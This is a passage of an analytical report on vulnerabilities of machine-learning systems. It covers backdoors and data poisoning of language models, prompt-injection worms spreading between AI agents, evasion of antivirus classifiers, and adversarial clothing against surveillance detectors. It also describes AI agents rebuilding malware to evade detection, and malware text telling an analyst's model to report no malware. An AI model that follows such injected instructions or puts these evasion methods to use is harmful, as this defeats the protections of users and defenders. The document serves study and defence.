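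Flaws can also spread between communities of developers. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pretrained models for image recognition. The Zoo listed only 39 models, but scripts could convert them for six other machine-learning frameworks, so a flawed model could reach people who had never used Caffe.

### Twenty systems with a 5 percent chance of a flaw

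Suppose 20 hospitals each run a system with a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw. If each system came from a different supplier, those chances might be independent. But if the flaw would be in a part that all 20 systems share, there is a 5 percent chance that all of them have it and a 95 percent chance that none do.

| | Independent flaws | One shared part |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
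| Chance that no system fails | 36% | 95% |
| Chance that at least one fails | 64% | 5% |
| Chance that all 20 fail | 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶ | 5% |

When systems share a component, the average number of failures stays the same, but it is much less likely that any of them fails and vastly more likely that they all fail together. Whether this is worse than using separate components depends on how the harm adds up. If one hospital's system fails, ambulances can go to the next hospital, but not if all 20 fail on the same night. If the flaw only misprints appointment letters, 20 misprints in one week are probably no worse than 20 spread over a decade.

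Defenders can also pool their efforts. If the 20 hospitals jointly pay for a thorough inspection that cuts the chance of a flaw in the shared part from 5 percent to 1 percent, the expected number of failures falls to 0.2. There is still a 1 percent chance that all 20 fail, but most hospitals would reasonably prefer this to 20 suppliers that nobody inspected properly. A provider that hosts the shared model can repair it for every customer at once.

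This argument is weaker for a model that people download. Each user has to learn of the flaw, know that their product contains the model, download the repaired version and adapt it again. Attackers also have reason to put more effort into a flaw that gives access to 20 hospitals than into one that gives access to a single hospital, so the 5 percent may rise as a component becomes popular.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

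Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same model. Much of the research on it concerns hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that monoculture can harm the hiring firms. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues studied applicants whom every firm rejects. They also examined the hypothesis that models with shared components produce correlated outputs.

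Buying models from different suppliers may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so independent, random errors would have matched a third of the time. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random errors.

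Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, as the component-sharing hypothesis predicts. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

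Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Students who had never met would probably also agree on more than a third of their errors. The results therefore don't prove that the models share a hidden component, but whatever the cause, shared errors are a problem for anyone who relies on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

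A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that N correlated ones are worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two judges. Ten judges are equivalent to ten independent judges if ρ is 0, but to only one if ρ is 1. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model on forecasting questions. At that correlation, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand copies to only about 1.5.

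*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher error correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations probably overstate the problem, because the paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models forecast the same events. If three sensible forecasters each give an event a 10 percent chance and it happens, they will all have large errors in the same direction.

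Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of these applicants were presumably poor candidates whom any firm should reject, so the 20 percent reflects both good judgment and shared error.

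Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Peng and Garg that monoculture can help applicants on average, because about as many people get jobs as without it and those with offers have more firms to choose from. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. But these results concern unintentional errors. An attacker looks for the inputs on which every model fails, so an average over ordinary applicants is a poor guide to how much damage an attack could do.

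### A backdoor that survives retraining

A backdoor in one model can pass to another model built from it. Gu and colleagues trained a backdoored model to recognise American traffic signs, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. On ordinary signs, the model was almost as accurate as one without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested it on them would not have noticed the problem. But it classified over 90 percent of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake, with 95 percent confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign with a real Post-it note.

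They then played the part of a customer who downloads the model and adapts it to Swedish signs:

1. Keep the early layers, which detect shapes and colours.
2. Replace the last layers, which turn those detections into labels, because the Swedish data has five classes of sign instead of three.
3. Train the new layers on clean Swedish photographs.

For this test they used a version of the backdoor that causes random errors instead of a chosen label.

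| Swedish model built from | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored model | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored model with the trigger signal amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

Retraining replaced the link between the yellow square trigger and the American labels, but it didn't change the neurons that responded to the square. Those neurons still fired in the Swedish model and disrupted its new layers. The attacker could strengthen the effect by amplifying them, but this also lowered accuracy on clean signs, which might make a customer suspicious. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the customer had retrained the early layers too.

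### About 250 documents

Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process. An attacker who can only publish web pages depends on a developer collecting them. One might expect those pages to matter less as developers train larger models on more text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text.

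This is compatible with Kearns's result that an attacker may have to corrupt about 9 percent of the training data, because that attacker wants to raise the overall error rate and has to outweigh the clean data. A backdoor affects only inputs with the trigger. Ordinary web pages almost never contain the trigger, so adding more clean text to the poisoned examples does little to weaken their effect.

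An attacker could plausibly place 250 documents in training data. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that attackers could tamper with up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text as it appears in training sets. If several developers collect the same pages, one set of documents could poison competing models that share no weights.

It is less clear that the backdoor would still work in a finished product. In a separate experiment on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive.

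Poisoning also works during fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. Fine-tuning can weaken an old backdoor or add a new one, so a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model shouldn't assume that it has removed any backdoors. Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, so a backdoor that triggers a complicated action might need more poisoned documents.

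### When one model's output is another's instruction

A hospital, a bank and a school that download the same component all inherit any flaw in it. Connected systems can also spread an attack while they run. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading email, running commands or sending messages. The model receives its owner's request and the documents it reads as a single stream of text. If an attacker puts an instruction in one of those documents, the model may follow it. This attack is called prompt injection.

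Suppose the hospital has one agent that reads referral letters, another that looks up patient records and a third that sends email. A malicious letter reaches only the first agent, which can't open records. But the first agent sends its summary to the second, and if the summary repeats the letter's malicious instruction, the second may follow it and pass it to the third. The attack can then reach Anna's record even though the agent that looks up records never reads outside mail.

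Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) showed in *Here Comes The AI Worm* that an attack can spread between email assistants that look up old messages before replying. Their worm, Morris II, was a message that made an assistant leak confidential data and forward the message, which then entered the next assistant's stored mail. They also built a filter that, in their tests, caught every copy of the worm and wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of other messages, which would mean three false alarms a day for someone who gets 200 messages.

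In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested chains of agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 360 combinations of user request and malicious document. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, a self-copying instruction could spread further than one that didn't copy itself, which had difficulty getting past the second agent. GPT-4o was less resistant overall than GPT-3.5. It recognised and ignored the malicious text more often, but when it didn't, it copied and carried out the instructions more accurately.

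Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The instruction reached all 10 agents in a small town after 4.7 rounds on average, and all 50 in a larger one after about 11. These simulations used a trick that made agents rate the instruction as an important memory, and without it the infection soon died out.

### Experiments on real agent software

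These 2024 tests used simplified applications. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a worm on an isolated network against unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an open-source agent with over 40,000 active installations. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the worm's instructions, carried them out after a restart and passed them on. Of 2,250 trials with five language models, 63 percent succeeded. The rate ranged from 40 percent with Kimi K2.5 to 84 percent with MiniMax M2.5.

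The most reliable route was a shared component. A malicious add-on from the software's public marketplace succeeded in 82 percent of trials and spread furthest, through an average of 4.8 agents in chains that the researchers capped at five. When agents had to retype the instructions, the wording drifted and the average fell to 3.0.

An infection grows if each infected agent infects more than one other on average. With five contacts per agent and a success rate of 84 percent, each infects 4.2 others (5 × 0.84). Even at 40 percent, each infects 2. Zhang and colleagues use these numbers to project an epidemic across all 40,000 installations, but they acknowledge that real channels are busier than their test network and that people might notice and step in. The projection also assumes that every installation is in regular contact with others, which seems unlikely for software that many people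 run as a personal assistant.

Using a variety of agent frameworks may not stop an attack from spreading. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested three frameworks and found that a worm could pass between them through a shared messaging channel without adaptation. It needed only an agent that read messages and acted on them. The models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were fairly old by then.

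A mix of agent types can even sustain an infection that would die out in each type alone. Suppose each infected email assistant infects on average 0.5 other email assistants and 0.6 coding assistants, and each infected coding assistant infects 0.5 other coding assistants and 0.6 email assistants. Neither type could sustain the worm alone, but together each infected agent produces an average of 1.1 new infections. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) calculates a figure of 1.092 for a similar invented case, which would fall to 0.381 if the systems were isolated and limited in what they store.

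### What has happened outside the laboratory

None of these worms escaped or harmed a real user. The same is true of AgentHopper, which *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes as a demonstration that spread between coding assistants through code repositories. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different kind of program, also run on a test network, in which a language model plans break-ins and copies itself from one computer to the next.

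Matsuoka reviewed the evidence up to 5 August 2026 and separated laboratory results from confirmed incidents. The confirmed incidents included attacks through trusted software distribution, worms in software packages, agents that published packages themselves and agents that crossed the boundaries set for them. These incidents happened separately, and Matsuoka found no public case in which someone planted a hidden instruction in many agents, triggered it later and caused destruction across all of them.

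Inherited flaws are an established danger in ordinary software. The full chain through language-model agents is still hypothetical, and Matsuoka reasonably does not predict that it will happen.

### Isolation, provenance and diversity

Isolation limits what an infected system can reach. Zhang and colleagues compared two of OpenClaw's built-in settings. One restricts the commands an agent may run, and the other, a sandbox, confines all the agent's actions to a copy of the system that disappears when the session ends.

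| Setting | Saved the worm | Carried out its instructions | Passed it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands prevented the immediate damage, but agents still spread the worm. The sandbox stopped the worm completely, yet none of the 82 readable configuration files that the researchers found on GitHub had the sandbox switched on, though published files may not be typical. Because OpenClaw is a shared component, its developers could protect most new installations by making the sandbox the default.

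However, an agent in such a sandbox also loses changes that its owner wanted to keep. Zha and Wang found that the only permission setting that fully stopped their worm also stopped legitimate work. One OpenClaw user, who complained that approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day, went back to an older version. Less drastic designs may be enough. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that four changes to the architecture of a six-agent system cut the success rate of injections from 31.2 to 4.2 percent. If those rates applied to each of five contacts, each infected agent would infect an average of about 0.2 others instead of 1.6, so the worm would die out.

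Provenance checks establish where a component came from. A publisher can sign a file with a secret key or post its hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. These checks take little effort, but they only help if people use them. Gu and colleagues found 22 entries linked from the Model Zoo with no hash. One popular model had a hash that didn't match its file, and none of its 24 comments mentioned the mismatch. A valid signature proves only that the file is the one the publisher released. If a developer unknowingly trained a model on 250 poisoned documents, the poisoned model would still pass these checks.

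Using several suppliers is the most expensive of these defences, since a hospital with three models has to test, update and pay for all three. It helps most when an attacker has to defeat every model at once. If three models each miss a dangerous drug interaction 5 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three miss it about once in 8,000 cases. Correlated errors would make this more frequent. But if the hospital connects three agents so that an attacker who fools one can reach the rest, each new supplier adds another way in. If each agent has a 5 percent chance of a flaw, the chance of at least one way in rises from 5 percent with one agent to about 14 percent with three.

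## Malware detection

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, describe commercial antivirus products as a mix of signatures (byte patterns from known malware), cloud lookups, behaviour monitoring and machine learning. They cite earlier research showing that most detection still comes from static checks, which examine a file without running it. Most of the attacks below target those checks.

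### What a static classifier reads

A Windows program consists of headers, which tell the operating system how to load it, followed by sections of code, data and resources such as icons. Rigaki (2025), in *Offensive Applications of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, explains how researchers usually turn such a file into features. They record its size, its timestamp, the names and sizes of its sections, the readable text it contains, and how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. They also measure the entropy of different parts of the file:

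H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of bytes with the value i. A single repeated byte gives an entropy of 0, and an even mix of all 256 values gives 8. Compressed or encrypted code comes close to 8. Malware authors often use compression to hide their code, but so do the makers of ordinary installers, so the classifier has to weigh entropy together with everything else.

Some classifiers learn patterns directly from a program's raw bytes. Dynamic analysis instead runs the program on an isolated machine and records what it does.

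### Why a program is harder to alter than a photograph

In an image, the features are the pixels, and an attacker can set each one separately. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out why this fails for software. Let z be a program and φ(z) its list of features. An attacker may be able to calculate a change δ that would make the classifier answer "benign". They then need a real program whose features are φ(z) + δ, and there is no general way to work back from a list of features to a program. The altered program also has to satisfy four constraints:

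- Available transformations: the attacker may, for example, be able to add code but not remove any.
- Preserved semantics: the program must still do what it did before. No general method can prove this for every pair of programs, so the attacker has to run tests.
- Plausibility: the program should look normal to a human analyst.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive routine cleaning, such as the removal of code that never runs.

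Meeting these constraints also changes other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unintended changes side-effect features, η. The attacker ends up with the feature vector φ(z) + δ + η.

Suppose a detector adds up weights for the features of a phone app and flags any app with a total above 0. A malicious app scores 2. Harmless apps often have a certain kind of settings screen, which has a weight of −3, so adding one should bring the total down to −1. But a working settings screen needs supporting code, which has a weight of 1.5, so the total is 0.5 and the detector still flags the app. The attacker usually can't calculate the effect of the supporting code in advance and has to build the app to find out.

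Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack with a real program is possible only if some permitted change to the features would fool the classifier. A defender who could rule out every such change would therefore be safe from attacks that use real programs. But the existence of such a change doesn't guarantee that an attack is possible, because there may be no real program with the changed features.

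Constraints on how malware can be modified didn't protect one Android detector. Researchers added working code from harmless apps to malicious ones and automatically produced thousands of apps that evaded the detector, usually in a few minutes each. They also evaded a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly to force attackers to change more features. The attack was white-box, so it is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary criminal could do.

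Malware authors are free to make large changes to a file. Yang and colleagues tested a method that changed or added over three times as many bytes as the original file contained.

This freedom can also be a problem for the attacker, because a search that only lowers the malware score may end at features unlike those of any real file. Biggio and colleagues addressed this in 2013, in early work on evading detectors of malicious PDFs. Their "mimicry" attack penalized features that were rare in the training data, according to Pierazzi and colleagues.

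### Copying an antivirus product

Rigaki explains that antivirus products are hard to copy because they normally return only a verdict, and because submitting a stream of slightly modified files may alert the vendor.

In *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, Rigaki and Garcia (2022) trained surrogate models that agreed with antivirus products up to 99 percent of the time, using fewer than 4,000 queries. Surrogates for stand-alone classifiers reached similar agreement with less than 4 percent of the original training data. Malware designed with the surrogates evaded the real targets, but less often than malware designed by querying the targets directly. The surrogates were still useful because direct attacks on antivirus products took a long time and were easy to detect when the product was online.

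Yang and colleagues retrained two of these surrogate designs on 11 products and compared them with their own system, AVHunter. The table compares AVHunter with the better of the two older designs on three of the products and on the average for all 11.

| Product | Product's own accuracy | Agreement of older surrogate | Agreement of AVHunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Defender | 96.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
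| ClamAV | 93.9% | 92.9% | 96.8% |
| F-Prot | 66.2% | 94.8% | 97.9% |
| Average of 11 products | 91.5% | 94.7% | 97.4% |

Windows Defender classified 96.7 percent of the files correctly, so a perfect malware detector that had never queried it would agree with it that often, which is more often than the older surrogate did. High agreement may therefore show only that the copy and the product are both good at recognising malware. The F-Prot result is much better evidence of copying. F-Prot got about a third of the files wrong, and AVHunter's copy must have reproduced at least 94 percent of those errors to agree with it so often.

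AVHunter also predicts which parts of a file a product's verdict depends on. Yang and colleagues altered parts of malware files, recorded when the verdict changed, and trained a model on the results. For 93 percent of the samples, fewer than 20 bytes were decisive. ClamAV's signatures are public, so they could compare the bytes they had found with those signatures. Where they could locate the matching signature in a file, the bytes overlapped with it 97 percent of the time. An antivirus product's verdicts can thus reveal some of the vendor's signatures.

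This attack took far more queries than the earlier one. AVHunter averaged 67 scans for each of about 120,000 malware samples, or roughly 8 million scans per product. Yang and colleagues could do this because they ran the products on their own computer, with no limit on queries. A vendor that did the scanning on its own servers would have a much better chance of noticing the attack.

They then altered only the predicted regions of each malware file, aiming to preserve its behaviour. On average, 84 percent of the files evaded the product, compared with 9 and 21 percent for two general methods. In a separate test of 48 programs, 44 still worked after the change. If that rate applied to the larger set, about 77 percent would both evade the static scan and run. The researchers left out files over 1 megabyte and focused on samples with few decisive bytes. They acknowledge that behaviour monitoring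 or cloud analysis might still catch the altered files.

### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, the Australian company Skylight Cyber showed that adding certain text to a malware file could get it past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that relied heavily on a neural network. The text did not change what the program did. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), Cylance had built its model to recognise trusted software, and the model relied too much on specific strings to do so.

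Security Affairs' *BlackBerry Cylance addresses AI-based antivirus engine bypass* reports that the bypass worked on over 83 percent of 384 malicious files, and that Skylight published it without giving Cylance time to prepare a fix. In Cylance's own tests, the success rate was 50 percent. Even at that rate, an attacker who tries five different malicious files has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts succeed independently.

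BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, replied that this was "not a universal bypass" but a way round one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The company added checks for tampering to the software that extracts features, adjusted the model to detect when some features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Customers received the patch automatically from 21 July, three days after the disclosure. BlackBerry also asked SE Labs, an outside testing firm, to examine the new version (*Bypass Remediation Independently Validated*, 2019).

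The company's reply describes the product fairly, since memory protection and script control were separate components, but it doesn't address the criticism of the model. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings and make similar attacks harder, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering." It based this partly on attacks against image classifiers, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files limits attackers more than the structure of images does.

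### Shared samples and poisoned labels

Developers of malware detectors need a constant supply of new malware, and many use the same sources. Yang and colleagues, for example, combined two public research collections with files from VirusShare and VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files. They used Windows Defender's labels to count the malware families in their data. If a company goes further and uses other vendors' verdicts to label its training files, its detector will also learn those vendors' mistakes.

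An attacker could try to cause such mistakes. When Yang and colleagues copied predicted regions from malware into harmless programs, nine of the 11 products raised false alarms, at an average rate of 81 percent. The researchers found no region that worked on the other two. Suppose someone altered a popular program in this way and uploaded it to a shared collection. Several products would flag it, another company might add it to its training data as malware, and that company's next model might block the real program. An attack on one vendor's detector would then cause an availability breakdown at another. The experiment supports only the false alarms, because nobody trained a new detector on the altered files. A company that tests each new model on trusted software would also have a good chance of catching the problem.

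How much poisoned samples can do depends on the model. Xi (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Cybersecurity and Computer Vision*, describes work by Kloft and Laskov on detectors that flag anything far from the average of their training data. If k poisoned samples lie at a distance d from the average of n honest ones, they move the average by

kd / (n + k)

If 20 poisoned samples lie 50 units from the average of 980 honest ones, they move the overall average by 1 unit. The attacker can move it further by adding more samples or more extreme ones, but the defender can discard extreme samples. A backdoor may not face the same limit, because backdooring language models took about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of how much clean text they trained on. This would need to be tested separately for malware detectors.

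### What the training data could reveal

Much of the malware used to train a detector comes from public collections, so learning that the training data contains a well-known virus harms nobody. The harmless files in the training data are more sensitive. Yang and colleagues note that public datasets rarely include such files because of copyright, so vendors must find their own. If a vendor uses files from customers' computers, membership inference could reveal that a company uses a particular unreleased program.

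A spy might also want to know whether a vendor has already captured a secret piece of malware. Detection alone doesn't show this, because a good classifier also flags malware it has never seen. The spy would need membership inference, which is harder when a product returns only a verdict. But a signature that matches something unique to the secret file would immediately show that the vendor had captured it, and AVHunter shows that attackers can locate signatures.

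### Agents that rebuild malware

Attackers don't need a surrogate if they can easily keep changing their malware until it works. In September 2026, Anthropic described a Russian espionage operation it calls GTG-20006, which used Claude this way. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

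According to Anthropic, the group's AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware, repeating this until it was undetected and ready for use. People intervened mainly to refine the agents' instructions. Some of the malware was also designed to stop security updates on the victim's computer, so that the computer would not receive new signatures for detecting malware.

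Malware authors have always rewritten programs after vendors learned to detect them. Each new signature used to force skilled people to do more work, but automation reduces that work. Anthropic argues that attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past detections faster than defenders develop them. The qualification is important because Anthropic doesn't say how many rounds the agents needed, which products they evaded or how long each version survived. Anthropic also made the model the group used, and no outside source has confirmed the agents' role.

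The account doesn't mention gradients or a copied detector, so the case fits the view that real attackers prefer simpler methods. But it also suggests that trial and error is becoming easy enough to compete with the methods in research papers.

### Text written for the analyst's language model

Analysts increasingly use language models to read suspicious code and summarise what it does. In June 2025, the security company Check Point reported a malware sample containing text that told such a model to ignore its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. This is prompt injection, with the malware as the malicious document. The attempt failed on the models Check Point tried.

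Like the text in the Cylance bypass, a hidden prompt takes almost no effort to add, because text that the program never uses can't stop it from running. But legitimate programs have little reason to contain instructions to an AI analyst, so a simple search for such phrases could flag the file before a language model reads it. The greater danger is probably in automated systems where the model can close a case or release a file from quarantine without a person checking its answer.

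### How far one bypass spreads

Skylight said in its original post, archived by the AI Incident Database, that it believed its process would work on other "pure AI" products. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* said it was unclear which other products fit that description or how well the method would work on them. Skylight's strings exploited a peculiarity of Cylance's model, so there was little reason to expect the same altered file to fool a competing product. Researchers could repeat the process on another product and find different strings, but that would be a new attack of the same kind rather than the spread of the first.

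Tests of several products support this distinction. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) tested the evasion method MalGuise on five antivirus products. It succeeded 11 percent of the time against Kaspersky, 32 percent against ClamAV, and 71 percent against a Microsoft product, with the Kaspersky and Microsoft rates being the lowest and highest of the five. Using a different setup, Yang and colleagues found that MalGuise succeeded 26 percent of the time against Kaspersky and only 6 percent against ClamAV. A result for one product is evidently a poor guide to results for another, or even for the same product in a different test. AVHunter did well against all 11 products it was tested on, but it used a separate surrogate for each, so its results don't show that one altered file could evade them all.

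Products with shared parts are the exception. Avast and AVG belong to the same company, and their results in Yang's tests were almost identical. AVHunter evaded each of them 80 percent of the time, MalGuise did so 5 percent of the time, and the remaining method 2 percent. Buying both products would probably add very little protection.

Combining different kinds of detection gives more protection. Suppose 84 percent of altered files get past a static scanner, and an email filter and a behaviour monitor each stop half of the files that reach them. If the three make errors independently, 21 percent of the altered files get past all of them. After the Cylance bypass, the CERT Coordination Center recommended this kind of layering and advised developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

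Recent improvements to the static layer are promising but limited. Yang and colleagues applied general alterations to malware and found that AVHunter's models still detected 90 percent of it, compared with 63 percent for the better of the older surrogates. This suggests that learning which parts of a file matter can make a detector more robust. They didn't report how well these models resist changes aimed at those parts, the kind of changes they had used to evade the commercial products.

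Ordinary updates didn't help much either. Over seven months, AVHunter's average agreement with seven regularly updated products fell only from 97.5 to 95.9 percent, and its evasion rate fell by about 7 percentage points. Yang and colleagues suggest changing signatures more often, choosing randomly among several sets, and giving unreliable answers to anyone who seems to be probing the product. They didn't test these defences, and unreliable answers could harm an honest customer whom the vendor mistakes for an attacker. More frequent updates also wouldn't help a computer if malware like GTG-20006's had already stopped it from receiving them.

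## Surveillance and face recognition

Someone who wants to fool a camera controls only their own appearance, while the lighting, the distance and the camera also affect what reaches the model. They have less control over the model's input than a malware author, who controls every byte of the file that a detector reads.

Surveillance software that identifies people normally uses two kinds of model. A detector searches each image for people or faces, draws a box around each candidate and gives it a confidence score. A recognizer then works out whose face is in the box. It turns the face into a vector, a list of numbers that should be similar for two photographs of the same person and different for two people. The vector that a system stores for later comparison is called a template. One common way to compare a new vector a with a template b is cosine similarity:

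cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a system reports a match above 0.5, and a new photograph of Anna scores 0.8 against her template. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes an earlier attack in which a patterned face mask lowered the ArcFace recognizer's average similarity by 0.554. A drop of that size would lower Anna's score to about 0.25, so the system would not match her.

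Someone who fools the detector raises no alarm, while someone who fools only the recognizer still appears on the screen as a person, with the wrong name or none. Clothes that hide a body from a person detector may leave the face visible to a separate face detector.

### Printed glasses and a cardboard patch

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed patterned frames and stuck them onto ordinary glasses, at a cost of about 22 cents a pair. They tried dodging, in which the wearer wants the recognizer to pick anyone else, and impersonation, in which the wearer wants it to pick a particular person. For impersonation, they searched for the pattern r that minimises

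Σ loss(x + r, target) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The sum runs over several photographs x of the wearer, so the pattern doesn't depend on one pose. TV penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and NPS penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

On a computer, invisible changes to the whole face could also fool the recognizers. These changes altered each pixel value by 1.7 on average, but printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9, which would hide them. The glasses worked because they put strong colours in a small area where people expect to see something.

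Three of the researchers wore the glasses to test them on two recognizers whose weights they knew. Dodging succeeded on 80 to 100 percent of images. Impersonation was less reliable, especially when the recognizer reported a match only above a confidence threshold. With that threshold, two of the six impersonation attempts still worked on every image, the success rates of two others fell from about 88 percent to 75 and 48 percent, and those of the last two fell from about 16 percent to zero. The wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows, conditions closer to those of a door-entry system than those of a street.

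Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, attacked a person detector, YOLOv2, with a patch about 40 centimetres square that a person holds in front of their body. They used the same two penalties but minimised the detector's confidence that the image contained any object. With the patch digitally added to photographs, the detector found only 26 percent of the people it had found before, compared with 87 percent for a patch of random noise. They showed the printed patch working on video but did not measure how often it worked. The patch had to be in the right position, and it worked poorly against a detector with a different design.

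The patch works less well against the newer YOLOv5 detector. In a simulation in *AdvTiles* (2026), it hid people 12.6 percent of the time, about as often as random camouflage did (12.8 percent).

### Physical tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks use clothing that covers most of the body. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tested a printed shirt and trousers on two actors. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) tested clothes on five volunteers, meant to fool detectors that combine an ordinary camera with a heat-sensing one. *AdvTiles* tested clothing that looks like ordinary camouflage.

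| Clothing | Conditions | How often the detector missed the wearer |
|---|---|---|
| Shirt and trousers | 4 metres, all angles | 96% with no defence, 65–98% against nine defences |
| Visible-thermal clothing | 2 to 15 metres, all angles, iPhone 13 Pro and FLIR T560 thermal camera | 61–79% |
| Camouflage clothing | Indoors and outdoors, all angles | Over 90% at most angles |

Detectors sometimes miss people in ordinary clothing too. In the visible-thermal test, they missed 9 to 20 percent of them. In the *AdvTiles* simulation, the success rate of the designed camouflage fell from 96 percent at 3 metres to 61 percent at 9 metres, while that of random camouflage rose from 17 to 32 percent. The design therefore accounted for only about half of the apparent successes at 9 metres.

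Smaller patches do worse. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) tested patches displayed on a screen attached to life-sized cardboard cutouts of celebrities, from 2 to 9 metres away and up to 45 degrees to the side. The effect generally weakened with distance, but erratically. When real people carried the patches, most changes of position or rotation made the patches fail. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports high success rates for a 24-centimetre patch, but only at distances up to 1.5 metres. The paper calls this "far-range", though few surveillance cameras are that close to the people they film.

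How well a defence performs in tests also depends on what the person wears. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), two defences, LGS and NAPGuard, effectively stopped an attack that used a printed patch filmed with an iPhone 16 Pro. Against the shirt and trousers, the attack still succeeded 83 percent of the time with LGS and 96 percent with NAPGuard, the same as with no defence. A company that tested only patches could wrongly conclude that either defence was sufficient.

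### Why printed attacks weaken outside the laboratory

Printing and filming change an adversarial patch's pattern, which can weaken the attack. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that digital patches cut the average confidence of two detectors from 0.96 and 0.98 to 0.55 and 0.77. When the researchers printed the same patches and placed them in a real scene, average confidence was 0.88 and 0.93.

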